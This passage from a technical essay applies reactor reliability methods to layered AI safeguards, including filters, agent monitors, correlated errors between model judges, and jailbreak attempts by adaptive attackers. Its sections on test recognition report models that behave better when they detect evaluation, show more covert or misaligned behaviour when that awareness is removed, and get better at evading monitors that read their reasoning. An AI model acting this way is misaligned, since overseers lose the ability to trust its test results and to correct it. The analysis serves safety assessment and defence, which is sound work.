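The comparison puts the method based on doubt at a disadvantage, because that method allows a 10% chance that the pair is less reliable than it would be if its channels failed independently. The demand-class method assumes its conditions hold with certainty, and the last two rows assume the same of the pnp of 0.01.

The next table assumes the same doubt for all three methods. If the belief is false, the joint pfd may be anything up to A's 10⁻⁴. The figures are worst-case means after the 10,000 tests, without *C*.

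| Doubt about the belief | Not worse than independence | Demand classes | Possibly perfect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

If there is no doubt about the belief, the results differ by a factor of ten. Once the doubt reaches 10%, they are nearly the same, because most of each bound comes from the chance that the belief is false. That chance accounts for about 98% of the 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ bound in the first column.

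An assessor should therefore prefer the method that relies on the belief they can defend best, even if another method could give a lower figure. A demand-class argument with 1% doubt gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is better than the 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ from a 10% doubt about independence.

Reducing the doubt can also mean far less testing. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate that, for this pair, a claim of 10⁻⁶ needs 43,667 failure-free tests with a 10% doubt but only 1,055 with a 1% doubt.

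The channel figures are also uncertain. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that each channel is at least as good as its figure. Adding the 1% doubt about each channel to the 10% doubt about dependence gives 12%, and the mean after the tests rises from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. This holds even if A might be much worse than 10⁻⁴, because 10,000 successes of the pair make a much higher joint pfd unlikely. Before the tests, the same doubt about A could have made the bound too high to be useful.

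In its 2026 draft principles, ONR expects a safety case to identify its areas of uncertainty and apply enough conservatism to support its claims. If a safety case gave a figure of 10⁻⁶ without stating the doubt about it, a regulator could not check whether the case met this expectation.

### Evidence for each belief

Multiplying the two pfds requires the most evidence. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the joint pfd is at most 10⁻⁷, the pair would have to pass 30 million tests, which would take 57 years at one test a minute.

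A 10% doubt about "not worse than independence" is a weaker belief, but there is little to base it on. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest looking at the decisions developers made to keep the channels different, but nobody has shown how to turn a record of such decisions into a probability. Different ways of counting Knight and Leveson's pairs give doubts from 14% to 40%, which would put this system's mean between 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. The choice of count alone could decide whether the system meets a target of 10⁻⁵.

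Littlewood and Povyakalo also expect that seeing each channel fail alone, but never both together, could increase confidence that the pair is at least as reliable as it would be if the channels failed independently. In this system, the evidence would be slight. B should fail about ten times in 10,000 demands. If A handled all ten, the assessor could be 95% confident that A fails on at most 26% of the demands that defeat B. But the channel pfds already limit that share to 10%, since A's pfd is a tenth of B's.

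The demand-class bound relies on evidence from ordinary hardware analysis. Bishop and colleagues describe how engineers list the plant failures that create demands, such as a ruptured coolant circuit or a lost grid connection. For each plant failure, a fault tree, which analyses possible equipment breakdowns, gives the channel's pfd. B's highest pfd across these plant failures has to be at most 0.01. The assessor also needs evidence that a failure in one channel cannot cause a failure in the other, and that B has no design fault that affects only some demands in a class.

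The bound depends on which channel has the limit of 0.01, because the calculation multiplies that limit by the other channel's overall pfd. The same limit on A would give a weaker bound of 10⁻⁵. Without independence within each class, the bound can return to 10⁻⁴.

A limit of 0.01 in every class also rules out any event that disables both channels. If one demand in 100,000 coincided with such an event, these events would add 10⁻⁵ to the joint pfd, bringing it to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The possibly perfect channel gives the same total with *C* included.

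A pnp of 0.01 needs a very simple, thoroughly verified channel. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the established checks on aircraft software under the DO-178B guidelines are best understood as gathering evidence of possible perfection. They hope that experience with such software will lead to agreement on very low values of pnp. But a claim of low pnp is fragile, because they would require the whole channel to be replaced if a test or proof revealed a fault during assessment.

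More testing does not justify a smaller *C*. Taken literally, *C* is the probability of a fault that makes the system fail on every demand, and a single success would rule that out. But a shared misunderstanding might affect only rare demands, and the testers might share it too.

### Working back from a claim limit

If the regulator accepts nothing below 10⁻⁵, the assessor doesn't have to defend the beliefs behind the lower figures in full. Any one of these would be enough for this system:

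- a doubt of up to 23% about "not worse than independence", with the 10,000 tests
- a pfd for B of at most 0.1 in every demand class, with independence within each class
- a pnp of up to 0.1 for B, if the assessor can justify leaving out *C*.

After the tests, assessors need not argue over whether the doubt is 2% or 20% to support a claim of 10⁻⁵, although a lower doubt still provides a margin. For a claim of 10⁻⁶, the doubt could be at most 2.4%. Before the tests, the largest doubt that supports 10⁻⁵ is 9.9%, so an assessor with a 10% doubt narrowly misses the limit.

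An assessor who includes a *C* of 10⁻⁵ always gets a figure slightly above the limit, however good the channels are. If the regulator sets the limit at 10⁻⁴ because the system is complex, the assessor can claim no numerical credit for the second channel by any of these methods.

### An order of work

An assessor can start with the evidence that requires the fewest beliefs and continue only if the claim needs more:

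1. Find the required joint pfd and the regulator's claim limit. If the requirement is below the limit, a better calculation won't help, and the plant needs another safety measure or a special case.
2. Count the valid failure-free tests of the pair and of each channel. ONR expects every test to start with the system in the same state and to use the configuration that the plant will use. If the tests or the better channel's pfd already support the claim, stop there.
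3. Compare the channel logs with the assumed pfds. This system should have produced about one failure of A and ten of B. If B never failed, its figure is probably too pessimistic. If A failed five times, its figure is probably too optimistic, and every bound that uses it needs recalculating.
4. If one channel is simple hardware and its safety analysis gives a pfd for each kind of demand, try the demand-class bound. Most of the evidence already exists.
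5. If one channel is simple enough to verify completely, estimate its pnp and add *C*. This can work for software as well as hardware.
6. If both channels are complex, calculate the largest doubt that would support the claim, then ask whether anyone can defend a doubt that small.
7. Try full clear-box inference if the channels have failed often enough to show how much their failures overlap. Littlewood and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with different plausible priors. If the answer changes and there is no reason to prefer one prior, use the most pessimistic result.

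## Applying the methods to safeguards built from AI models

Developers of AI models also use redundant protection. One filter may check each request before the model answers it, and another may check the answer. If the model acts through software tools as an agent, a monitor may check each action before it goes ahead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers is that their failure probabilities multiply. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once only one time in ten billion, provided their failures are independent.

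The terms used for reactors apply fairly easily to AI safeguards. A harmful request or a dangerous action is a demand, and each filter or monitor is a channel. A channel fails when it lets a harmful case through, and the joint probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the share of harmful cases in real use that both channels let through. The comparison works best for ordinary use, in which nobody designs requests to get past the filters.

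### Where the comparison is loose

Whether a request is harmful is often a matter of opinion, whereas the correct response in a reactor test is clear. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of 174 fixed rules and four language models as safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. In one test set, an independent annotator disagreed with 31 of the 224 original labels. The test set's developers dropped those cases, so the remaining ones may be easier to judge than real ones.

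A judge could also refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. One OpenAI model referred 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Which rate to use depends on whether a human is there to review the referrals.

Some misses also do more harm than others, but all misses count equally in a pfd. An assessor can calculate a separate joint pfd for the most serious cases, though there will be fewer of them to test on.

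AI models change much more often than reactor software. Yang found that one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions, while a newer version missed 95. Users may not know which version they have. When Yang requested a particular version of Claude Opus, an older one answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases, and in 36 of those the only sign of the substitution was a field in the log naming the model. An assessor who pooled these results would be testing a mixture of two channels.

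The judges' verdicts also depend on how testers present the cases. When Yang gave the judges 100 cases one at a time instead of in batches of ten, 10% to 16% of their verdicts changed, depending on the model. The formulas for the joint pfd allow for the same case getting different verdicts, because a channel can have any probability of failing on a given demand. However, the tests have to present cases as the real system will.

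### Two filters and 10,000 harmful cases

Suppose testers run two filters on 10,000 cases labelled harmful, drawn from actual use of the service. Each filter misses 100 cases, including 20 that both miss.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| A catches | 80 | 9,820 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Each filter has a miss rate of 1%. If their misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 0.01%, or one case in the whole test. The observed joint rate is 0.2%, twenty times higher, and its 95% upper bound is about 0.29%. Adding the second filter therefore makes misses five times rarer, compared with a hundred times under independence.

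To support with 95% confidence a claim that the joint miss rate is at most 0.01%, about 30,000 tests without a joint miss are needed. This pair would probably miss about 60 of them, so it would have to improve before more testing could support the claim.

Labelling errors in one case per thousand could account for half of the joint miss rate. If ten of the 10,000 cases were really harmless, both filters would be right to let them through, but the testers would count them among the 20 joint misses. Testers can check for this quickly by re-examining only those 20 cases. Harmful cases wrongly labelled as harmless are harder to find, because they never enter the test.

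The filters could produce these counts without having any particular flaw in common. Suppose 500 of the cases are difficult, perhaps because they are in a language that appeared little in either filter's training. If each filter independently misses one in five of the difficult cases and catches everything else, each misses 100 cases and both miss 20. If difficult cases made up 20% of harmful requests in real use instead of 5%, 0.8% of harmful requests would get past both filters.

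Some kinds of content are much harder for filters to classify than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of filters on social media content and found that they caught only 48% of unsafe items on average. On items written for Instagram, their average score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity.

Some designers start from the product and adjust it for correlation. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, uses this formula:

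adjusted rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

Here ρ is 0 for independent layers and 1 for fully correlated ones. In the two-filter example, the ordinary correlation between the filters' misses is 0.19. Using 0.19 for ρ gives a joint rate of 0.024%, about eight times too low. The formula gives the right answer only if ρ is 0.65, which the assessor can't work out without already knowing the joint rate.

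The second filter can also block more harmless requests. In image classifiers and similar systems, missed detections reduce safety and false alarms reduce availability (*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, 2022). Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, adding the second filter stops 0.8 more harmful ones on average, but it may block almost 10,000 more harmless ones.

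### How much the errors of AI models overlap

Yang's measurements are close to the example. Two of the judges, both Claude models, missed about half of the same actions, while the misses of the fixed rules and one of those judges overlapped little more than expected by chance.

| Pair | Each misses | Product | Both miss | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 7.0% |
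| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.3% |

Yang expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint rate. For two equal filters, this is the logarithm of the joint rate divided by the logarithm of one filter's rate. The two hypothetical filters are equivalent to 1.35 independent layers. If referrals to a human count as misses, any two of Yang's judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09.

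Using judges from different companies made little difference. An OpenAI judge paired with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek was worth 1.26 layers, no better than a pair of Claude models.

The rules did well partly because the test suited them. They missed 53% of one group of 87 dangerous actions, which involved cloud systems and other areas the rules had not been written for. A judge paired with rules that miss this many would still leave about half of its own misses uncaught, even if the errors were fully independent. Yang also tried 558 risky commands from another team's collection. Every safeguard missed most of them, and the errors of the paired rules and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

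Improving one channel didn't always improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no action that any three judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but for each trio of judges, it caught two or three actions that all three had missed. A developer who compares filters only by their individual miss rates would choose the wrong one here.

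Yang could not determine why the judges missed the same actions. Hard cases account for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals. The rest could come from similar training or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

Much larger studies have compared language models on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

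These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. They also don't transfer to filters that can only allow or block, because two such filters that both miss a harmful request have necessarily given the same wrong answer. Still, the studies suggest that different models have learned similar misconceptions, which is a reason to expect filters built on them to miss some of the same requests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports from an experiment with twelve models that the programs AI models write also fail together.

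More accurate models had more similar errors in Kim and colleagues' data, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity increased with capability on both sets of questions it examined. Stronger filters can still make a better pair, but the pair may improve less than each filter does. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of cases and share 30% of their misses, and their successors each miss 1% and share 60%. Each filter's miss rate falls by a factor of ten, while the rate at which both miss the same case falls from 3% to 0.6%, a factor of five. Van der Meulen's contest programs showed a similar pattern.

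Developers may be able to choose models that differ more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much space is saved by compressing two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, after allowing for how often each character appears. They then compared this measure with the errors of 703 pairs of models on ten separate benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict this agreement (the corresponding averages were 0.141 and 0.139). The relationship is weak for individual pairs (a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for capability and meaning), so the compression measure can help a developer pick candidates but can't replace testing the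 models together.

Adding many models doesn't remove the overlap in their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote answered only 84.3% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%. If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on only about 0.003% of questions, even if each model were wrong half the time.

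A safeguard can make better use of disagreement than a legal adviser can, because a service can block a request whenever any filter flags it. Nobody can tell from 15 conflicting legal answers which one is right.

### Which arguments still hold

Testing the pair together works for AI filters as it does for reactor channels, provided the test cases represent real use and are not mostly variations of one another. A pair of filters also can't be worse than its better filter, and taking the better filter for each kind of demand still gives a safe bound. That bound should be more useful for AI filters than for reactors, because filters fail far more often in tests.

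Littlewood and Povyakalo's method depends on having little doubt that the pair is at least as good as independent channels. Such confidence seems hard to justify for two language models. All six pairs of judges in Yang's main test missed the same actions significantly more often than independent judges would, as did all ten pairs when Yang added the DeepSeek judge. If the doubt is near 100%, the bound before any joint tests is just the better filter's miss rate.

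The belief is more reasonable for fixed rules paired with a language model, since none of those four pairs showed significant overlap. But Yang says this did not establish independence. For the rules and the OpenAI judge, the odds of one missing an action could be between a third and ten times as high when the other has missed it as when the other has caught it.

A learned filter can't plausibly be called possibly perfect, because it learns from examples and has no complete specification against which it could be proved correct. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes monitors learned from data from those based on rules, but using rules isn't enough to make a filter possibly perfect either. Yang's rules are meant to recognise dangerous commands from their text, and such commands can take endless forms.

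A hard-coded limit on what an agent can do is a better candidate. For example, a payment service might refuse any transfer above $1,000. If an AI monitor misses 5% of oversized transfers, and there is a 1% chance that the limit contains a fault, Littlewood and Rushby's bound gives a joint pfd of at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ for oversized transfers. The assessor would have to add an allowance for anything the monitor and the limit share, such as a record with the wrong amount. The limit also would not stop an agent from making a hundred transfers of $900.

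Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) say in *Assurance 2.0* that the steps in a safety argument should be deductive, meaning the conclusion must follow from the stated evidence. Inferring that two filters that each miss 1% will together miss 0.01% fails this requirement unless the argument includes a premise about dependence and evidence for it.

### What developers would have to report

Developers are more likely to describe their layers of safeguards than to report how often all the layers fail together. Yang reviewed several published designs for controlling agents and found no measurements of how one checkpoint's errors relate to another's. A useful report would give the number of harmful cases, how many each layer missed, how many the layers missed together, and the exact versions tested.

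SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model on requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also uses separate classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. With all production safeguards on, the system refused the task throughout. With the classifiers off, an early variant of the model rarely refused. The model's refusal training, one of the two channels, was therefore failing on most demands, and a test of the whole system would not have revealed this. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

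Tests that switch off each layer in turn can supply the records needed for clear-box inference if the testers use the same cases each time and log every result.

In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It advises reading the results together with the evidence that the model recognises when it is being tested.

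### Models that recognise tests

A reactor program is not designed to respond to any differences between simulated and real inputs, but a language model may detect small signs that a scenario is artificial and behave better because of them. The tests then no longer represent real use, even if they contain the right mix of demands.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A monitor's pfd can therefore increase when developers update the model it monitors, even if the monitor stays the same.

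Two experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to represent being tested. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which covert behaviour increased when researchers removed the reasoning where a model noted that it was being evaluated.

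Suppose an agent and its monitors pass 10,000 tests without a failure, but the agent recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 provide evidence about real use, so the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure rises from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. If the agent recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence about real use. The assessor usually can't measure the share of tests the agent recognises, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. OpenAI warns that a model's reasoning about being tested may not remain visible as training continues.

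The monitors could have the same problem if they are language models. A monitor that is stricter in obvious tests will seem more reliable than it is, and two monitors built on the same model may both be less strict on the same real cases.

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests. Anthropic rewrote test scenarios to make them more plausible and used a classifier to check their realism, and both measures lowered the rate at which models recognised them. Replaying recorded cases from real use goes further, because a model can't treat a test differently from real use if the input is exactly the same. This is straightforward for a filter that reads one request and gives a verdict, but a replay for an agent stays exact only until the agent's first new action, after which the testers have to simulate how the outside world responds.

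## When the demands come from an adversary

A joint pfd predicts how a system will handle the next demand only if that demand comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. Accidents meet this condition fairly well, because the way a pipe bursts doesn't depend on the protection system's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for the demands that the system handles worst.

Suppose two filters both miss one in a million of the harmful requests that ordinary users send. If an attacker finds a wording that gets past both and sends nothing else, the joint failure rate becomes 100%, even though the filters haven't changed. The rarity of such wordings then matters less than whether one exists and how hard it is to find.

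In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) concluded that security never has the fixed operational profile found in reliability work. Attackers give up methods that fail and invent others that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start.

### From one attempt to a thousand

The two filters tested on 10,000 harmful requests both missed 0.2% of them. If each of an attacker's *N* attempts independently has a chance *q* of getting past both, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

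1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With a *q* of 0.2%, this probability is 86% for 1,000 attempts. If the filters' errors had been independent, *q* would have been 0.01% and the probability 9.5%. Keeping it below 1% for the same number of attempts requires a *q* of about 10⁻⁵. Supporting that value at 95% confidence takes 300,000 tests without a joint miss. *N* includes everyone's attempts, so a thousand people trying once each pose the same risk as one person trying a thousand times.

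The result depends heavily on how the attempts are related. If the attacker sends the same request 1,000 times to filters whose verdicts never change, the chance of success stays at 0.2%. An attacker who learns from failures can raise it above 86%.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models an attacker who has to beat each defence only once. If there are *n* defences and each fails with probability *p*, the attacker makes on average *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts before beating them all. For two filters that each miss 1% of attacks, that is 198 failed attempts. An attacker who had to beat both filters in the same attempt by chance would need about 500 attempts at the measured joint rate, or 10,000 if the filters' errors were independent.

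More layers help much less against an attacker who learns from failed attempts. The ten independent techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* would all fail at once only one time in ten billion, but Lohn's learning attacker beats them after about 90 failed attempts. The attacker must be able to tell which defence stopped each attempt, so a service can make learning harder by not revealing this.

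A *universal jailbreak* is a method that gets an AI model to answer almost any harmful request. Once somebody publishes one, everyone else needs only a single attempt, so the original rate hardly matters. The important quantities are then how long such a method takes to find and how long the developer takes to block it. Suppose the safeguards hold for 180 days on average before somebody finds one. If the developer blocks it in a day, the safeguards are broken 0.55% of the time. If blocking it takes 30 days, they are broken 14% of the time, and an attacker can wait for one of those periods.

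### Treating effort as the random quantity

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that even deliberate breaches are random to the system's owner, who can't predict when somebody will next succeed with a new method. They are replying to some security specialists who conclude that probability doesn't apply to attacks because attackers act deliberately. People once made the same objection about software, whose failures also look random only because nobody can predict the demands.

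Their argument covers only new kinds of intrusion. After the first success, attackers may use the same hole intensively until somebody closes it.

Littlewood and colleagues had already proposed measuring the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. Time is a poor measure because a system that nobody attacks can go years without a breach. Effort can include money, skill, the size of a bribe, and hours spent studying a copy of the system elsewhere.

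In the simplest model, every hour of effort has the same chance of causing a breach, so the formula for failure-free tests still applies. If testers attack a system for 3,000 hours without success, an assessor can be 95% confident that a breach takes at least 1,000 hours on average. At that level of confidence, someone who attacks for 100 hours has at most a 9.5% chance of success. But a hundred such attackers put in 10,000 hours between them, and the upper bound on the chance that at least one succeeds is then close to 100%.

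Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the chance per hour is constant. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but they also learn, which has the opposite effect. The two effects might roughly cancel, though there was no evidence that they did. A hundred attackers are also not necessarily as dangerous as one who works a hundred times as long, because they may all try the same few ideas. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, followed this up with two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

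### How much work a second channel adds

Redundancy can multiply an attacker's work or add almost nothing to it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the 13 root servers that keep the internet's address system running. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of guessing one. If all 13 share a software flaw, the other 12 add very little to the attacker's work. If corrupting one server subtly misleads the rest, having 13 gives the attacker more places to start.

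Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculate the extra effort of attacking a motor controller with three encrypted channels. To send it false commands, an attacker must find the keys of two channels by trying possible keys one after another. Let τ be the number of keys the attacker can try, as a share of all possible keys. If the channels use the same key, the chance of success is τ. If they use different keys, the attacker does best to work on one channel until its key is found, then use any remaining tries on a second. Averaged over when the first key is found, the chance of success is about τ²/2.

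| Chance of success the attacker wants | Effort with one shared key | Effort with two different keys | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 times |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 times |

The second key therefore helps most when each key is already hard to find. If an attacker can search most of the possible keys, a second key only doubles the work. The calculation also applies to a 1-out-of-2 protection system whose two channels have different keys, if the attacker must break both to prevent a shutdown, but breaking one would be enough to cause a needless shutdown.

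Multiplication works here because the designers choose the keys independently and at random, but nobody chooses the blind spots of two AI filters that way. Gashi and colleagues warn that even with keys, finding the first might make the second easier to find.

They also consider flaws that the attacker knows about and the designer doesn't. Suppose five suppliers sell encryption products and one product is secretly flawed. A designer who uses a single product throughout has a 20% chance of giving the attacker control. If the designer uses a different product in each of three channels, the attacker can't control two channels this way, but there is a 60% chance that the attacker can read the messages on one.

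### Attacks that change the channels

An attacker may also tamper with the channels themselves. *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (Popov, 2017) represents a successful attack as adding new failure regions to a channel of a 1-out-of-2 system. The channel can then fail by accident on demands it used to handle. Maintenance removes the added regions by patching the software or restoring a clean copy.

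Both channels are much more likely to fail together when attacks on them are synchronised. Suppose each channel normally has a pfd of 10⁻³, but attackers disable it completely for 1% of the time. If the attacks on the two channels are unrelated, and so are the channels' ordinary failures, the joint pfd is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the attackers always disable both channels together, the joint pfd is 10⁻², about 80 times higher. Popov's more detailed model also gives results more than ten times worse for synchronised attacks than for independent ones.

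An assessor can therefore use the ordinary joint pfd only while both channels remain as they were when tested. Checking the installed software against a clean copy helps to show that neither has changed, provided an attacker can't also alter the checking program.

### Whether anyone can measure the overlap

Even if attacks are random from the owner's point of view, the assessor still has to estimate how likely they are to get past both safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) explains why the obvious experiment, attacking each safeguard separately and seeing which harmful tasks get past both, can mislead. The attacker adapts to each safeguard, so the same task may get past one with one prompt and past the other with a different prompt. In the deployed system, a single prompt has to get past both.

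Suppose attackers get the same ten tasks past both defences, A and B, but every prompt that works on one fails on the other. The overlap is complete when counted by task and zero when counted by prompt. Neither count shows whether an attacker facing both defences together could find a prompt that beats both. The paper treats these as three separate quantities and shows that the overlap in tasks does not bound the other two.

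It also shows that a defence can perform well on average and still fail under attack. One layer in a stack of seven used the model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack shifted the layer's readings into the range for harmless prompts.

Yang notes the same limit in his own results. Fixed rules paired with an AI judge behaved almost like two independent layers, but only on actions that nobody had adapted to the defences. He warns developers not to treat that result as protection against an attacker who looks for actions that both layers miss.

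Littlewood and Strigini accept that the estimates will be rough. They expect useful statistics on vandalism by large crowds but almost none on a single attack by a hostile government. They argue that people judge systems "sufficiently secure" anyway, and that stating the probabilities lets others examine the judgement. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that reliability assessors meet inputs nobody thought of, although no adversary is searching for those inputs.

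These replies justify using probability to compare designs and expose assumptions, but they don't make a joint pfd measured on ordinary demands valid for an adversary's demands. An assessor needs results from capable people attacking the complete system, and those results hold only for attackers with similar skill and resources.

### What happens to each method

Past operation without failure is the weakest evidence, because it may be that nobody has seriously tried to cause one. The product of the two channels' average pfds can't be relied on either, because both averages depend on a mix of demands that the attacker can change. A stated doubt about whether the pair is worse than independent has the same problem, even if that doubt is small for ordinary demands, because an attacker searches for the demands on which both channels fail.

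The rule that a pair is no worse than its better channel still applies, but to the attacker's effort. Getting past both channels takes at least as much effort as getting past the harder one, provided that adding the second channel doesn't give attackers a new way in.

Bounds based on demand classes weaken because attackers control how often each class occurs. Littlewood and Strigini apply these bounds to pairs of intrusion detectors, and recommend measuring each detector separately for every kind of attack. The following figures show why an average isn't enough:

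| Kind of attack | Share in tests | A misses | B misses | Better channel misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The bound on the joint miss rate is 0.6% when each class of attack is weighted by its share of the tests. It rises to 10% if attackers use only unfamiliar methods, and the 10% bound holds only if they can't pick out the attacks in that class that B handles worst. An assessor can still rely fully on a class in which one channel blocks every attack.

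This is why a simple channel that may be perfect keeps much of its value. In the earlier example of a payment service, the bound of 5 × 10⁻⁴ relied partly on an AI monitor. An attacker might get every oversized transfer past the monitor, so the assessor can claim only a bound of 1%, the chance that the hard-coded limit contains a fault. But this figure does not grow with the number of attempts, because if the limit has no fault, every attempt will fail. A proof that it has none must cover everything an attacker can do, including changing the limit or its inputs.

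### Limiting the number of attempts

A service can also stop an attacker from making the thousand attempts. If it closes an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker with one account has about a 4% chance of success at the joint miss rate of 0.2%. With 100 accounts, the chance is 98%. The protection from this limit therefore depends on how well the service stops people from opening extra accounts.

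Lohn calculates how much detection helps when attackers learn. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to beat, and every attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the attacker. He puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%.

This is much too low, because the formula uses the average number of attempts for every attacker, when some will be lucky and need far fewer. An attacker has about a 51% chance of beating any one defence before being detected, so about a 1 in 22,000 chance of beating all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 22 defences. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since each extra defence roughly halves an attacker's chance of success, but this too assumes that the defences fail independently.

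### Numbers for AI safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put attacker effort into a safety case. Its example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice who has less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a *red team* to attack the assistant's safeguards by trying to get a set of harmful requests answered. The developer records how long this takes and adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans.

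The calculation then delays the novice by that amount. Suppose 30 days with an unprotected assistant would give a novice some chance of success, and getting past the safeguards for the same requests takes another 60 days. The novice now needs 90 days to reach the same chance, and many will have given up by then. Combining this with estimates of how many people try, how long they persist and how much harm a success would do gives the expected harm. Subtracting the harm expected without the assistant gives the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the harm without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant by mistake. Taken literally, it would make any working safeguard appear to reduce risk below its original level.)

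Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example values, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold, so a developer who reacts within one month stays below it. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, and that causing harm takes months of work. They say this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain values. Even so, it uses a quantity that red teams can measure, whereas they can't measure a joint pfd for attackers.

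Such measurements now exist, though they vary widely and go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money and reports a more than hundredfold spread across four models. For the best two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, which is still within the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice.

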